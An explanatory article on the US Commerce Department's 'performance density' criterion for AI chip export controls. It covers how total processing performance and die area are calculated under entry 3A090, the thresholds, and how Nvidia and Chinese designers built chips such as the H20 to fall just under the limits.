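# Performance density: the US export-control measure of AI chip processing power per unit of chip area

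## Why the United States began to measure processing power per unit of area

Performance density is a chip's total processing performance, a score for how much arithmetic it can do each second, divided by the area of its logic silicon in square millimetres. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls, adopted the measure in October 2023 as one of its criteria for restricting sales of AI chips to China and several dozen other countries.

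### Chips, dies and licenses

An AI chip is a processor built to do a very large number of multiplications and additions at once, because training or running a neural network consists mostly of these operations. Many AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first developed for video games, and the American company Nvidia dominates the market. The die is the part of the chip that does the computing. It is a single piece of silicon cut from a round wafer, and one packaged chip may hold several. Dies for AI chips tend to be very large. *All In*, an analysis of the 2023 rules by the research firm Rhodium Group, gives an area of 826 square millimetres for Nvidia's A100, more than eight times that of the processor in an iPhone 11.

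A chip's arithmetic speed matters because training a model takes many operations. Developers repeatedly adjust billions of numbers inside the model using a large body of data, and each adjustment requires arithmetic. Models trained with more operations have tended to perform better, a pattern that researchers describe with "scaling laws". *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a policy paper in favor of tight controls on chips, cites a correlation of over 95% between the amount of computing used to train a model and its scores on standard benchmarks. Chips are also easier to regulate than data and algorithms because they have to be physically shipped, which makes them harder to move across a border unnoticed.

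The computing in a training run is roughly the number of chips, times the speed of each, times how long they run. IAPS's *Introduction to AI chip making in China*, a think tank primer written after the 2023 rules, says the most capable systems need tens of thousands of chips, and that the number is growing. Most of the trouble BIS ran into comes from the fact that an export control applies to one chip product at a time, while training depends on the combined computing of many chips.

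BIS lists sensitive goods, software and technology in the Commerce Control List. Each entry has a code and a technical description, and a company whose product fits the description must check whether the destination requires an export license, meaning BIS's permission for the shipment. BIS can announce in advance how it will treat applications, and for advanced chips going to China it mostly applies a "presumption of denial", meaning that an exporter should expect a refusal. BIS also claims authority over many chips that foreign factories make with American technology or software. Without that claim the controls would have little effect, because TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry (a company that manufactures chips designed by others), makes the A100.

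### The two conditions of October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its first control on AI chips on October 7, 2022. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), it cited China's use of advanced computing in weapons design, military decision-making and the surveillance of citizens, and it created a new entry on the control list, 3A090. The entry covered only chips that met two conditions.

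The first concerned processing. An exporter took the chip's peak rate in trillions of operations per second and multiplied it by the bit length of the operation, which is the number of bits in each value it handles. The control applied if the result was 4800 or more. BIS gave the example of a chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit integers, or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers, both of which come to 4800. Multiplying by bit length puts fast, low-precision arithmetic on the same scale as slower arithmetic at higher precision.

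The second condition for the control to apply was that the chip's data links to other chips could carry at least 600 gigabytes per second, counting traffic in both directions but not the chip's connection to its own memory. Large models do not fit on one processor, so developers spread the work over thousands of them, and the chips must keep exchanging intermediate results. If the links are slow, processors sit idle and training takes longer (Reuters, *Nvidia tweaks flagship chips to skip China’s export ban*, Free Malaysia Today, 2023).

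Requiring both conditions kept the list of restricted chips short, as BIS intended. Kendler (2022), in *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, told exporters that BIS had scoped the measures narrowly to limit the damage to ordinary commerce. But it also meant that a designer could take a chip off the list by slowing its links, without reducing its processing power. The A100 was close to both thresholds. Its links ran at exactly 600 gigabytes per second, and Rhodium Group's figures for the chip give a processing score of about 4,990.

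### The A800 and the H800

On November 7, 2022, a month after BIS released the rule, Nvidia confirmed that it was offering Chinese customers the A800, a chip with slower links. According to the Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets US export controls* (2022), a Chinese distributor listed the links at 400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia had estimated that the limits put about $400 million of sales at risk in one quarter. Its spokesperson said that the A800 met the government's test and "cannot be programmed to exceed it". That assurance mattered because the control covered chips that were "programmable" to reach the restricted link speed, so a software setting that a customer could undo would not have been enough.

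The H800, a version of Nvidia's newer flagship, the H100, followed in March 2023. Nvidia said the cloud computing units of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were already using it, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nvidia tweaks flagship H100 chip for export to China as H800*. Nvidia cut the transfer rate more deeply this time, from 900 gigabytes per second to 400. It also lowered the H800's performance on 64-bit arithmetic, which is important for scientific simulation but matters very little for AI. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) describes both export models as otherwise basically identical to the originals.

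Analysts disagreed about how much the slower links reduced performance. Wayne Lam of CCS Insight told Reuters that the A800 was a clear downgrade for a datacenter that uses thousands of chips together. In *Wafer Wars*, Patel, Xie and colleagues (2023) judged performance in actual AI applications to be nearly identical despite the slower links, and reported that Nvidia had shipped hundreds of thousands of the two chips to China.

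The most useful evidence of the restriction's effect came later, in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), which describes how DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, designed a large model around the H800. During training, its engineers avoided tensor parallelism, which splits the arithmetic of a single layer of the model across several chips and therefore needs constant traffic between them. They fitted each server with eight fast network connections to make up for some of the lost link speed, and they scheduled the work so that chips computed while data was in transit. The restriction made DeepSeek do extra engineering and give up one standard technique during training, but it did not prevent the training run. BIS had reached much the same view by the autumn of 2023, when it wrote that chips outside the 2022 control could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

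### The gap that a simple repair would leave

The obvious fix was to delete the condition on links. The A800 and H800 had kept the processing power of the chips they replaced, so a limit of 4800 on processing power alone would restrict both. Before BIS made its revision, Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told The Economist that a control based purely on computing power would be simpler than looking for a "sweet spot" between power and link speed. But he said it would mean extending the restrictions to less powerful chips, which could catch the graphics processors in the video-game industry, a market worth $40 billion a year.

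The United States extended the export controls to weaker chips because a buyer who cannot get one fast chip can order several slower ones. Suppose a designer cuts an A100 in half and sells the halves as separate products. Each half scores about 2,500, well below the threshold of 4800. With the link condition gone, the rules also don't limit how quickly the halves may exchange data, so a customer can buy twice as many, wire them together, and have about the same computing power as before. Patel and colleagues described this loophole in general terms, as an AI supercomputer in which no individual chip crosses the threshold.

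When a designer splits a large chip into smaller ones, the customer pays for extra packaging, circuit boards and cabling. But small dies are easier to manufacture, so the designer would recover part of the added cost at the factory. In an example from Rhodium Group, 20 random defects on a wafer ruin 20 of the 66 dies that fit at the size of the A100's, but only 20 of the 600 that fit at the size of a phone processor's.

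BIS could have responded by lowering the processing limit until the halves exceeded it too. But a limit that low would also have covered older datacenter chips and many gaming cards, which reach moderate scores because they are large. Hardly anyone was proposing to keep the gaming cards out of China.

Dividing by area solves much of this problem. Cutting a chip in half halves both its score and its area, so the ratio stays the same and the smaller chip still rates as equally advanced. An older chip that needs a large die to reach the same score has a low ratio, so a regulator can leave it uncontrolled. But the newest gaming chips are made with modern manufacturing processes and can be as dense as datacenter chips, so a density threshold alone would not exempt them. For those chips, BIS also considered whether the company had designed or marketed them for datacenters.

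### The reason BIS gave, and CSET's reading of it

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) said the new rule's density parameter was meant to stop buyers from getting around the control by "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips" that would together equal the restricted ones. The bureau was concerned about chips for training the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, which it linked to uses such as automatic target recognition, missile guidance and cyber attacks. It had studied the effect of the 2022 controls using press reports and other public sources, comments from the public, and information from the intelligence community.

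The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not name anyone in that passage who had done so. In its press release, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, BIS described the new threshold as "designed to preempt future workarounds", which suggests that it was more concerned with future workarounds like the A800 than with chips already on sale.

This is worth keeping apart from the removal of the link condition, which BIS carried out in the same revision. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, described the change as a trade in CSIS's *Updated October 7 Semiconductor Export Controls*: the government gave up link speed and took performance density in exchange. That is accurate as a list of what went out and what came in. But dropping the link condition was enough to restrict the A800 and the H800, since both were above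 4800. Density was for chips below that line. (Anyone who goes to the rule itself may be confused on this point, because BIS told one commenter there that it "retains" the link parameter. The revised control has no such condition, and the press release announces its removal.)

Hanna Dohmen and Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) offered a different account in December 2023. They thought officials had probably wanted to lower the processing limit from 4800 to 1600 to cover weaker datacenter chips that Chinese companies might buy in large numbers. That limit alone would also have restricted discontinued datacenter chips and consumer gaming chips, which the government did not want to control. On this reading, BIS added density and intended use as criteria to narrow the restriction.

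This is an inference, as CSET indicates with "may have" and "likely". CSET shares the concern BIS described about large numbers of weaker chips, but gives performance density nearly the opposite purpose. BIS says the measure extends the control to small chips that a limit of 4800 would miss, whereas CSET says it removes chips from a control that would otherwise begin at 1600. Both explanations can be right because they compare the final rule with different alternatives.

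The form of the rule somewhat supports CSET's reading. A datacenter chip that scores 4800 or more needs a license at any density, so density matters only for chips that score between the lower limit and 4800. BIS also confirmed part of CSET's reading when it explained that it exempted chips not meant for datacenters so that the expanded control would not cover more and more of them over time. For discontinued datacenter chips, CSET's reading rests mainly on where the thresholds fall, and the order in which officials developed the rule is not public.

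BIS announced the revised rule on October 17, 2023 and published it in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, on October 25. The press release gave the effective date as November 16, but the published rule set it as November 17.

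## How performance density is calculated and which chips it restricts

To classify a chip under the 2023 rule, an exporter needs the chip's total processing performance (TPP) and the area of its logic silicon. Companies had complained that the 2022 rule could be read to allow several ways of counting a chip's operations. The Bureau of Industry and Security agreed and rewrote the technical notes to entry 3A090 to give one method for calculating each number.

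### Total processing performance

The formula in the first note is:

**TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation**

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third (D = A × B + C). The factor of 2 is there because, by industry convention, data sheets count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. The figure on the data sheet is therefore usually 2 × MacTOPS, and the exporter multiplies it by the bit length to get TPP. Doubling the data sheet figure again would give twice the correct TPP.

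The bit length is that of the larger input to the multiplication. Many chips multiply 16-bit numbers but keep the running total in 32 bits, and BIS treats that as a 16-bit operation.

Most AI chips can work at several bit lengths, each with its own TPP, and the highest is the chip's official TPP. Nvidia's V100, a datacenter chip from 2017, performs about 15.7 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 500. But its tensor cores, circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers at once, perform about 125 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so the V100's official TPP is about 2,000. On newer chips, TPP is often the same at different bit lengths because halving the bit length doubles the speed. The A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 624 trillion at 8 bits, and its TPP is 4,992 at both.

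BIS tells exporters to calculate TPP from a chip's theoretical maximum processing rate, and to assume that this is the highest rate the manufacturer claims in its published material. Exporters don't have to run a benchmark, and the TPP is the same whether or not real software can reach that rate.

The third note requires exporters to use the chip's rate for dense matrices, where it skips no work. Nvidia's data sheets often give more prominence to the rate for sparse matrices, in which at least two of every four values are zero. Since 2020, Nvidia's tensor cores have been able to skip some of the work on these matrices. For the H100, the advertised 8-bit rates are about 3,958 trillion operations per second with sparsity and 1,979 trillion without it. The lower rate gives the correct TPP of about 15,832.

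Finally, the exporter adds up the TPPs of all the processing units on the chip. A data sheet usually gives a rate for the whole product, so this step mostly matters for packages that contain several dies. CSET notes that a bare die may have a higher TPP than the finished chip, because manufacturers often reduce performance during testing and packaging.

### Applicable die area

The fourth note defines performance density as TPP divided by "applicable die area", the total area in square millimetres of all the logic dies made with non-planar transistors. These transistors have a raised, three-dimensional channel instead of the flat one in older, planar transistors. CSET says they are typically made with manufacturing processes of 16 nanometres or below.

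Excluding planar silicon from the area prevents designers from lowering a chip's density by adding a large, nearly useless die made with a cheap, older process. Nvidia's L4, a small datacenter chip, has a TPP of about 1,940 and a die area of about 294 square millimetres, which gives a density of 6.6. If planar silicon counted, adding 315 square millimetres of it would bring the density just below 3.2, and the L4 would no longer need a license.

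In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for “Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items”* (2023), officials settled several questions about what to include:

- **Caches count.** These are blocks of fast memory on the logic die itself, and exporters must measure the whole of any die that they can't separate into parts.
- **High-bandwidth memory (HBM) does not count.** It sits beside the logic in separate stacks, and BIS classes it as memory.
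- **Chiplets count one by one.** A chiplet is a small die that designers combine with others in a package. Exporters include the non-planar logic chiplets and leave out the planar ones.
- **Every level of stacked logic counts.** Two logic dies of 400 square millimetres, one on top of the other, have an applicable area of 800, even though they take up only 400 on the board.

A chip's die area can be harder to find than its TPP. CSET analyzed more than 100 chips under the new rule but could not calculate the performance density of some because it could not find their die area. A reseller may have the same problem.

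### The thresholds

The two paragraphs of 3A090 combine TPP and density as follows.

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density | Requirement for a datacenter chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | 4800 or more | Any | Regular license |
| 3A090.a.2 | 1600 or more | 5.92 or more | Regular license |
| 3A090.b.1 | 2400 to under 4800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | License, unless an exception applies |
| 3A090.b.2 | 1600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 | License, unless an exception applies |

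Density affects the outcome only for chips with a TPP between 1,600 and 4,800. Within that range, the control begins at a lower density for more powerful chips. A chip with a TPP of 2,000 falls under the entry at a density of 3.2 or higher, and one with a TPP of 3,000 at 1.6 or higher. Paragraph .b.2 has no upper limit on TPP, so a chip with a TPP of 6,000 and a density of 4 fits both .a.1 and .b.2. If it is a datacenter chip, the stricter paragraph applies, because BIS does not let datacenter chips that meet .a use the exception.

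The Bureau of Industry and Security did not explain how it arrived at the thresholds of 5.92, 3.2 and 1.6, either where it introduced them or in the entry itself.

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* also lists these TPP and density thresholds for the January 2025 version of the entry. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) still used the definition of TPP in 3A090 when it changed its licensing policy for China in January 2026.

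A chip below the thresholds is "unrestricted" only under 3A090. It may still need a license if another entry covers it or if the buyer is on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign organizations that face additional restrictions.

### Datacenter chips and License Exception NAC

Density matters only for datacenter chips. Under a note to the entry, 3A090 does not apply to a chip with a TPP below 4800 if the company neither designed nor marketed it for datacenters. A non-datacenter chip with a TPP of 4800 or more falls under .a.1, whatever its density. Both conditions must be met, so a gaming chip advertised to datacenter operators counts as a datacenter chip. CSET says that BIS and compliance lawyers look for features that only a datacenter would need, such as a high-bandwidth connection socket, and read the company's press releases and data sheets.

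BIS also created a license exception called Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) that lets companies export some chips without a regular license. It covers datacenter chips in paragraph .b and non-datacenter chips with a TPP of 4800 or more, but not datacenter chips in paragraph .a. CSET's example of an eligible non-datacenter chip is Nvidia's RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card.

An exporter must notify BIS and wait up to 25 days before shipping an eligible chip to China or another destination under a US arms embargo. The notification must include the chip's TPP and performance density, the end user, the quantity, and a document showing how the chip was designed and marketed. An exporter who doesn't know the performance density can authorize BIS to ask the designer for it.

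The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may respond by requiring a license. BIS said in its guidance that eligibility does not guarantee approval. It declined to publish a list of eligible chips because its decision depends on the buyer, the intended use and the volume as well as the hardware. CSET calls the procedure an "expedited license", which is probably a better description than "exception".

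In April 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) split the exception in two. NAC continued to cover exports that require notification, and a new exception, Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA), covered those that do not, such as shipments to listed countries that are not under an arms embargo. BIS also clarified that exports to Chinese-headquartered companies require notification wherever the companies are. CSET had read the original rule as allowing exporters to ship an RTX 4090 to a Baidu subsidiary in Vietnam without any license.

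For chips that need a regular license, approval depends heavily on the buyer. CSET expected BIS to refuse a license to sell an H100 to an Alibaba subsidiary in Saudi Arabia but to approve one for the Saudi subsidiary of OVHcloud, a French company.

### Four Nvidia chips

The table applies the rule to four datacenter chips, using commonly quoted specifications. Rates are for dense matrices, in trillions of operations per second.

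| Chip | Peak rate | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Performance density | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 at 16 bits | about 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 3A090.a |
| H100 | 1,979 at 8 bits | about 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 3A090.a |
| L4 | 242.5 at 8 bits | about 1,940 | 294 | 6.6 | 3A090.a |
| V100 | 125 at 16 bits | about 2,000 | 815 | 2.5 | Unrestricted |

The A100 narrowly meets both conditions of paragraph .a. Reducing its TPP by 4% would lower the TPP to just under 4800 and the density to 5.8, moving the chip to paragraph .b. To fall outside 3A090, a chip of that size would need a TPP below 2400, less than half of the A100's. The H100's TPP and density are both more than three times the paragraph .a thresholds.

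The V100 is unrestricted and the L4 needs a regular license, even though the V100 has a slightly higher TPP. The V100's performance density is lower because it uses almost three times as much silicon for about the same peak rate. For an L4 to be unrestricted at its present TPP, its die would have to be larger than 606 square millimetres, about twice its actual size.

CSET describes performance density as a proxy for how advanced a chip is, and Nvidia's products mostly support this. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* found that none of the company's datacenter chips released before 2019 met the thresholds, while most of those released from 2020 onward did.

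### What happens when a designer splits a chip

Cutting a chip into *n* equal parts leaves its density unchanged:

**(TPP ÷ n) ÷ (area ÷ n) = TPP ÷ area**

If a designer split the H100 into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 3,958, so a control based only on a TPP of 4,800 or more would not cover them. But each chip would still have a performance density of 19.4 and fall under paragraph .a. The same would be true if the H100 were split into nine equal chips, each with a TPP of about 1,759.

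If the H100 is divided into ten parts, each has a TPP of about 1,583. This is below the floor of 1,600, so the density of the parts no longer matters and none of them needs a license under 3A090, even though together they have the same peak arithmetic performance as the original chip. Real chips would not divide this cleanly, because each part needs its own connections to memory and to other chips. These connections take up area and lower the density, but a lower density would not bring a part back under the control.

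CSET explains that exporters must calculate TPP and density at the highest level of integration, up to and including a circuit board. US export regulations define "integrated circuit" broadly enough to cover several packages on one board. Two of the ten parts on the same board would have a combined TPP of about 3,166 at a density of 19.4, and the board would need a regular license. To avoid that, the buyer would need a separate board for each part.

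The rules do not appear to add up processing performance across separate boards. BIS controls whole computers through a separate entry, 4A090, which applies when a computer contains at least one chip that meets the limits in 3A090. On that wording, 4A090 would not cover a server with ten separate boards, each with a total processing performance below 1600.

The density threshold makes the workaround more awkward but does not rule it out. A buyer who could have replaced an H100 with four smaller chips under a simple limit of 4800 now needs ten, on ten boards, and has to connect them.

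### The highest unrestricted TPP for a given area

For a designer, the useful question is how much processing power a datacenter chip of a given size can have before 3A090 applies. The thresholds give the answer in three steps:

- Below a TPP of 1600, a chip is unrestricted at any density.
- From 1600 to just under 2400, its density must be below 3.2, so its TPP must be less than 3.2 times its area.
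- From 2400 to just under 4800, its density must be below 1.6, so its TPP must be less than 1.6 times its area.

At 4800 and above, no chip is unrestricted. Putting these together gives a limit for each size.

| Applicable die area | Highest unrestricted TPP |
|---|---|
| Up to 500 mm² | Just under 1600 |
| 500 to 750 mm² | Just under 3.2 × area |
| 750 to 1500 mm² | Just under 2400 |
| 1500 to 3000 mm² | Just under 1.6 × area |
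| Above 3000 mm² | Just under 4800 |

Increasing a chip's area from 750 to 1500 square millimetres does not raise the TPP it can have without being restricted. The A100, H100 and V100 dies are all a little over 800 square millimetres, which is close to the largest that chipmaking equipment can print, so a much larger chip needs several dies in one package. An unrestricted datacenter chip with a single die is therefore limited to a TPP of just under 2400, about 15% of the H100's.

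A designer willing to file a NAC notification faces looser limits, because the chip then only has to stay out of paragraph .a. Its TPP must stay below 1600 for areas up to about 270 square millimetres, below 5.92 times the area for areas from there to about 811 square millimetres, and below 4800 for larger chips.

The first row of the table is the least restrictive for a company with access to modern manufacturing, because it sets no limit on density. At the H100's density, a chip with a TPP just under 1600 would measure only about 82 square millimetres. Nine of them would take up about 740 square millimetres and have a combined TPP of almost 14,400, six times the limit for a single unrestricted chip of about that size.

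## How chip designers worked within the limits and what the measure misses

On October 24, 2023, a week after BIS announced the revised rule, Patel and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis considered whether Nvidia could make another special chip for China. They wrote that Nvidia had "no way to really game these rules", even with an entirely new design. They said the density limits would push Nvidia back to something like the V100 of 2017, and that it could not lower a chip's density by adding blank silicon, because the rule accounted for that. They concluded that no chip within the limits could efficiently run large transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's language models.

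Sixteen days later, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) reversed their position in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*. They reported that Nvidia already had samples of three new datacenter chips for China, the H20, L20 and L2, and would start mass production within a month. They estimated that the H20 outperformed the H100 by more than 20% at running language models.

The forecast was nearly right about processing power. The V100 has a TPP of about 2,000 and a performance density of 2.5, and the H20 is only slightly higher, at 2,368 and 2.9. The forecast was wrong about blank silicon and about how much a chip with so little processing power could do.

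### Four chips built to the limits

The table uses commonly quoted specifications for the three datacenter chips and for the RTX 4090D, a gaming card that Nvidia also made for China. Rates are in trillions of 8-bit operations per second on dense matrices.

| Chip | Peak rate | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Performance density | Limit it stays under |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 296 | about 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | TPP of 2400 |
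| L20 | 239 | about 1,912 | 609 | 3.1 | Density of 3.2 |
| L2 | 193 | about 1,544 | 294 | 5.3 | TPP of 1600 |
| RTX 4090D | 588 | about 4,707 | 609 | 7.7 | TPP of 4800 (non-datacenter) |

The H20 has the same full-size die as the H100, with much of its processing disabled. The disabled circuits still count toward the applicable die area because exporters measure the whole die. This keeps the H20's performance density below 3.2, the limit for a chip with a TPP between 1600 and 2400. The H20's TPP is 32 points below 2400. At 2400, the density limit drops to 1.6, which the H20 would exceed.

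Without the idle area, Nvidia would have needed a license. At the H100's density, a TPP of 2,368 takes only about 122 square millimetres of logic, and a chip that small would fall under paragraph .a. Patel and colleagues were right that adding cheap planar silicon could not lower performance density, since the rule leaves it out of the area. But the rule does count idle circuits made with a modern process, and Nvidia could get them by switching off parts of a die it already manufactured.

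The L20 is limited by density instead. FPSBench's *GPU Comparison* lists its die at 609 square millimetres, which allows a TPP of up to about 1,949 at a density of 3.2, and the L20's TPP is about 2% below that. The L2's TPP is below the floor of 1,600, so its density makes no difference. The L2 has the same die area as the L4, which needs a regular license, but about four-fifths of the L4's peak rate.

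Nvidia only had to keep the RTX 4090D, a gaming card, below a TPP of 4,800. Tom's Hardware's *'Clarified' US sanctions do not impact Nvidia RTX 4090D 'Dragon' or H20* (2024) lists the card with 114 active processor blocks and a TPP of 4,707, compared with 128 and 5,285 for the RTX 4090. Reviewers found it about 10% slower in AI work. Tom's Hardware also reported that Nvidia had not fully locked the card, so owners could raise its clock speed until it performed like the original. BIS takes a chip's peak rate from the manufacturer's published figures, which a customer's later adjustments don't obviously change.

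The L20 and the RTX 4090D use the same die design, but the RTX 4090D, a gaming card, has about two and a half times the TPP. If Nvidia had designed or marketed the card for datacenters, its performance density of 7.7 would have put it in the most restricted group.

Some Chinese designers, who depend on TSMC to manufacture their most advanced chips, made similar cuts. Reuters reported in June 2024 that two of them, MetaX and Enflame, had submitted downgraded designs to TSMC in late 2023 to comply with the restrictions. MetaX's downgraded chip was the C280, and by then the company had run out of its more powerful C500 in China.

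### What the limits cost a buyer

It takes seven H20s (6.7 before rounding up) to match the peak processing power of one H100. Together they contain about 5,700 square millimetres of logic silicon, compared with 814 for the H100. Eleven L2s would also match the H100, with about 3,230 square millimetres. But the L2 has no high-bandwidth memory, and the buyer would have to house and connect eleven cards without the fast links that Nvidia puts on its larger chips.

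Nvidia also paid for the extra silicon. Of the three datacenter chips, only the H20 needs CoWoS, TSMC's method of packaging logic beside HBM. CoWoS capacity was already scarce, and Patel and colleagues had expected it to catch up with demand late in the second quarter of 2024. They dropped that forecast after including demand for the H20.

The thresholds are fixed while new chips get faster, so the gap between the chips Nvidia can export and its best chips grows. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* puts the TPP of the B300, Nvidia's most powerful datacenter chip of 2025, at 23.6 times that of the H20. The B300 offers 5.16 times as much TPP per dollar, which is probably the better guide to what a Chinese buyer lost, since the two ratios imply that a B300 costs more than four times as much as an H20. Both ratios compare only processing power, so they are less useful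 for buyers who mainly need something else from a chip.

### Why the H20 is good at generating text

A language model answers a prompt in two phases. It first processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. Then it generates the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip must reread the model's parameters from memory, along with stored data about the text so far. The speed of the second phase usually depends on memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can read and write its memory. Neither TPP nor performance density includes memory bandwidth.

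*Think Before You Grid-Search* (Liu, 2026) compares chips by dividing their peak arithmetic rate by their memory bandwidth. The H100 can perform about 590 operations for each byte it reads (1,979 trillion operations and 3.35 trillion bytes per second). The H20 can perform about 74, because its arithmetic rate is far lower and its bandwidth slightly higher, at 4 trillion bytes per second. When a task needs fewer operations per byte than the chip can perform, part of the chip's arithmetic capacity sits idle.

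Text generation needs few arithmetic operations per byte read from memory. Liu modeled 16 H20s running a 671-billion-parameter model similar to DeepSeek-V3.2. With 64 requests in progress, text generation needed about 11 operations per byte, so an H20 using 80% of its memory bandwidth would use only 12% of its processing power. By the same formula, an H100 would use about 1.5%. Nearly all of the processing power that Nvidia removed to make the H20 would have gone unused in this task.

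When bandwidth is the only limit, the H20 should generate text about 19% faster than the H100, which is close to the advantage that Patel and colleagues reported. In processing prompts, where arithmetic is the limit, the H100 should be up to 6.7 times as fast. These ratios are theoretical, but Liu's measurements on a working H20 cluster suggest the data sheets are a fair basis for them, since the chips reached 81% of their advertised bandwidth and 89% of their advertised 8-bit arithmetic. The H20's advantage shrinks as a server handles more requests at once, because each read of the parameters then serves more tokens, which raises the amount of arithmetic per byte.

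Training resembles prompt processing, since the model works through long stretches of text in parallel. Training on H20s therefore suffers most of the slowdown expected from the TPP figures, and takes six or seven times as many chips, or as much time, as training on H100s. The 2023 rule had dropped the condition on link speed, however, so Nvidia could give the H20 the H100's full 900 gigabytes per second, compared with 400 for the H800.

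Performance density also misses differences in memory between restricted chips. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, the H100 and H200 each contain one logic die of the same design, but the H200 has more and newer memory. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) lists the H200's memory bandwidth as 4.8 trillion bytes per second and describes the upgrade as aimed at text generation. That is 43% more bandwidth than the H100 has, yet the two chips have the same TPP and performance density.

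How much this matters depends on what the controls are for. BIS wrote the 2023 rule with frontier model training in mind, and limiting arithmetic made sense for that purpose. IFP's *The H20 Problem* argues that circumstances have since changed. Developers now use inference, the running of a trained model, to produce synthetic training data and for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by generating answers and receiving scores for them. Models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 also give better answers when they generate more text first. *Ban the H20*, published in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, adds that AI agents and automated AI researchers would run for long periods and multiply the demand for inference. Both pieces favor restricting the H20, for which the US government began requiring licenses in 2025.

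The critics of the measure seem to be right on this point. A designer can reduce a chip's processing power to meet the limit while keeping its bandwidth, which the measure doesn't count, as with the H20.

### Ning and Wentzlaff's alternative

Nvidia made its China chips by cutting down existing products. A company that designed for the limits from the start might do better. In *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, Princeton researchers Ning and Wentzlaff (2025) tried to find out how much better. They identified which chip features the rules constrain, then modeled many combinations of features, a method called design space exploration, to find the compliant designs that would perform best.

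The optimized designs did 4% better than a restricted chip at processing prompts and 27% better at generating text. One would expect a larger gain in text generation if the rules limit arithmetic but not memory. However, the gains depend on which restricted chip is used for comparison, and they would not hold against the H100, whose peak arithmetic rate is more than six times that of any unrestricted single-die datacenter chip under the 2023 thresholds. The results are also for modeled chips that nobody has manufactured.

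Ning and Wentzlaff then asked how well a regulator can predict a chip's performance from the numbers in the rule. Chips with the same theoretical arithmetic rate can differ widely in how fast they run a language model, so a limit on that rate alone will restrict some slow chips and miss some fast ones. Adding limits on architectural features made the range of predicted performance 42.4 times narrower in the best case, though other combinations of limits narrowed it less. Even a much smaller improvement would let BIS set a threshold closer to the performance it is worried about.

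One proposal would use architectural limits instead of testing whether a company designed or marketed a chip for datacenters. A regulator would specify features that make a chip good for games but inherently poor at AI, and companies could export any chip with those features, regardless of its marketing.

A gaming card would be harder to convert for datacenter use if its weakness were in its circuits rather than its software. Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) point out in *Whack-a-Chip* that Nvidia reserves direct communication between chips for its datacenter products, but enforced this on the RTX 4090 only through driver software. In June 2024 a startup called Tiny Corp. released a modified driver that enabled the feature.

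Ning's doctoral thesis, *Computer Architecture Under Economic Constraints*, describes the current regulations as seemingly counterintuitive to how architects approach chip design. For example, architects normally try to get as much performance as they can from silicon area because it costs money, but the density limit makes a larger, emptier die easier to sell. Architectural limits could also create odd incentives. Designers would optimize against them too, and BIS would have to revise them as AI workloads changed.

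### What the chip industry asked for

When BIS published the 2023 rule, it asked for comments on how to refine the parameters in 3A090 to "more granularly cover only ICs [integrated circuits, or chips] that would raise concerns" for training large AI systems. It also wanted a more specific definition of chips not meant for datacenters.

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2024), whose members make up more than 99% of the US chip industry by revenue, replied in January. It suggested that BIS discuss technical parameters with one of its advisory committees, but did not offer a better formula itself. In the meantime, it suggested exempting mass-market chips, meaning those sold from stock at retail and designed for buyers to install themselves. The exemption would have covered most gaming cards, probably including the RTX 4090.

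The association saw no "national-security-based or other logical reason" to deny License Exception NAC to datacenter chips with a TPP below 4800 just because their performance density was 5.92 or more. It argued that BIS had already exempted non-datacenter chips below 4800, which showed that the government regarded chips at that level as less powerful, and that a high density did not make them more powerful.

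This is true of one chip, but BIS adopted the measure because of what many small chips can do together. The request was more reasonable than the argument for it, because NAC would still have required exporters to tell BIS about the sale, and BIS could have refused large orders. But the Semiconductor Industry Association also complained that exporters often can't say how many chips a customer will want, because customers buy a few samples before placing a larger order. If so, BIS would have had trouble spotting bulk purchases through NAC.

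The association's broader case was commercial. China accounted for 35% of US chip sales in 2022, and American companies fund research from such revenue. It argued that controls on only the most advanced products leave a Chinese competitor with a small market and a very expensive technical gap to close, but that extending them to weaker products makes the protected market large enough to justify the investment. The association had an interest in making this argument, but it is relevant to density because BIS introduced that measure partly to cover chips below the old limit.

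### Are performance thresholds futile?

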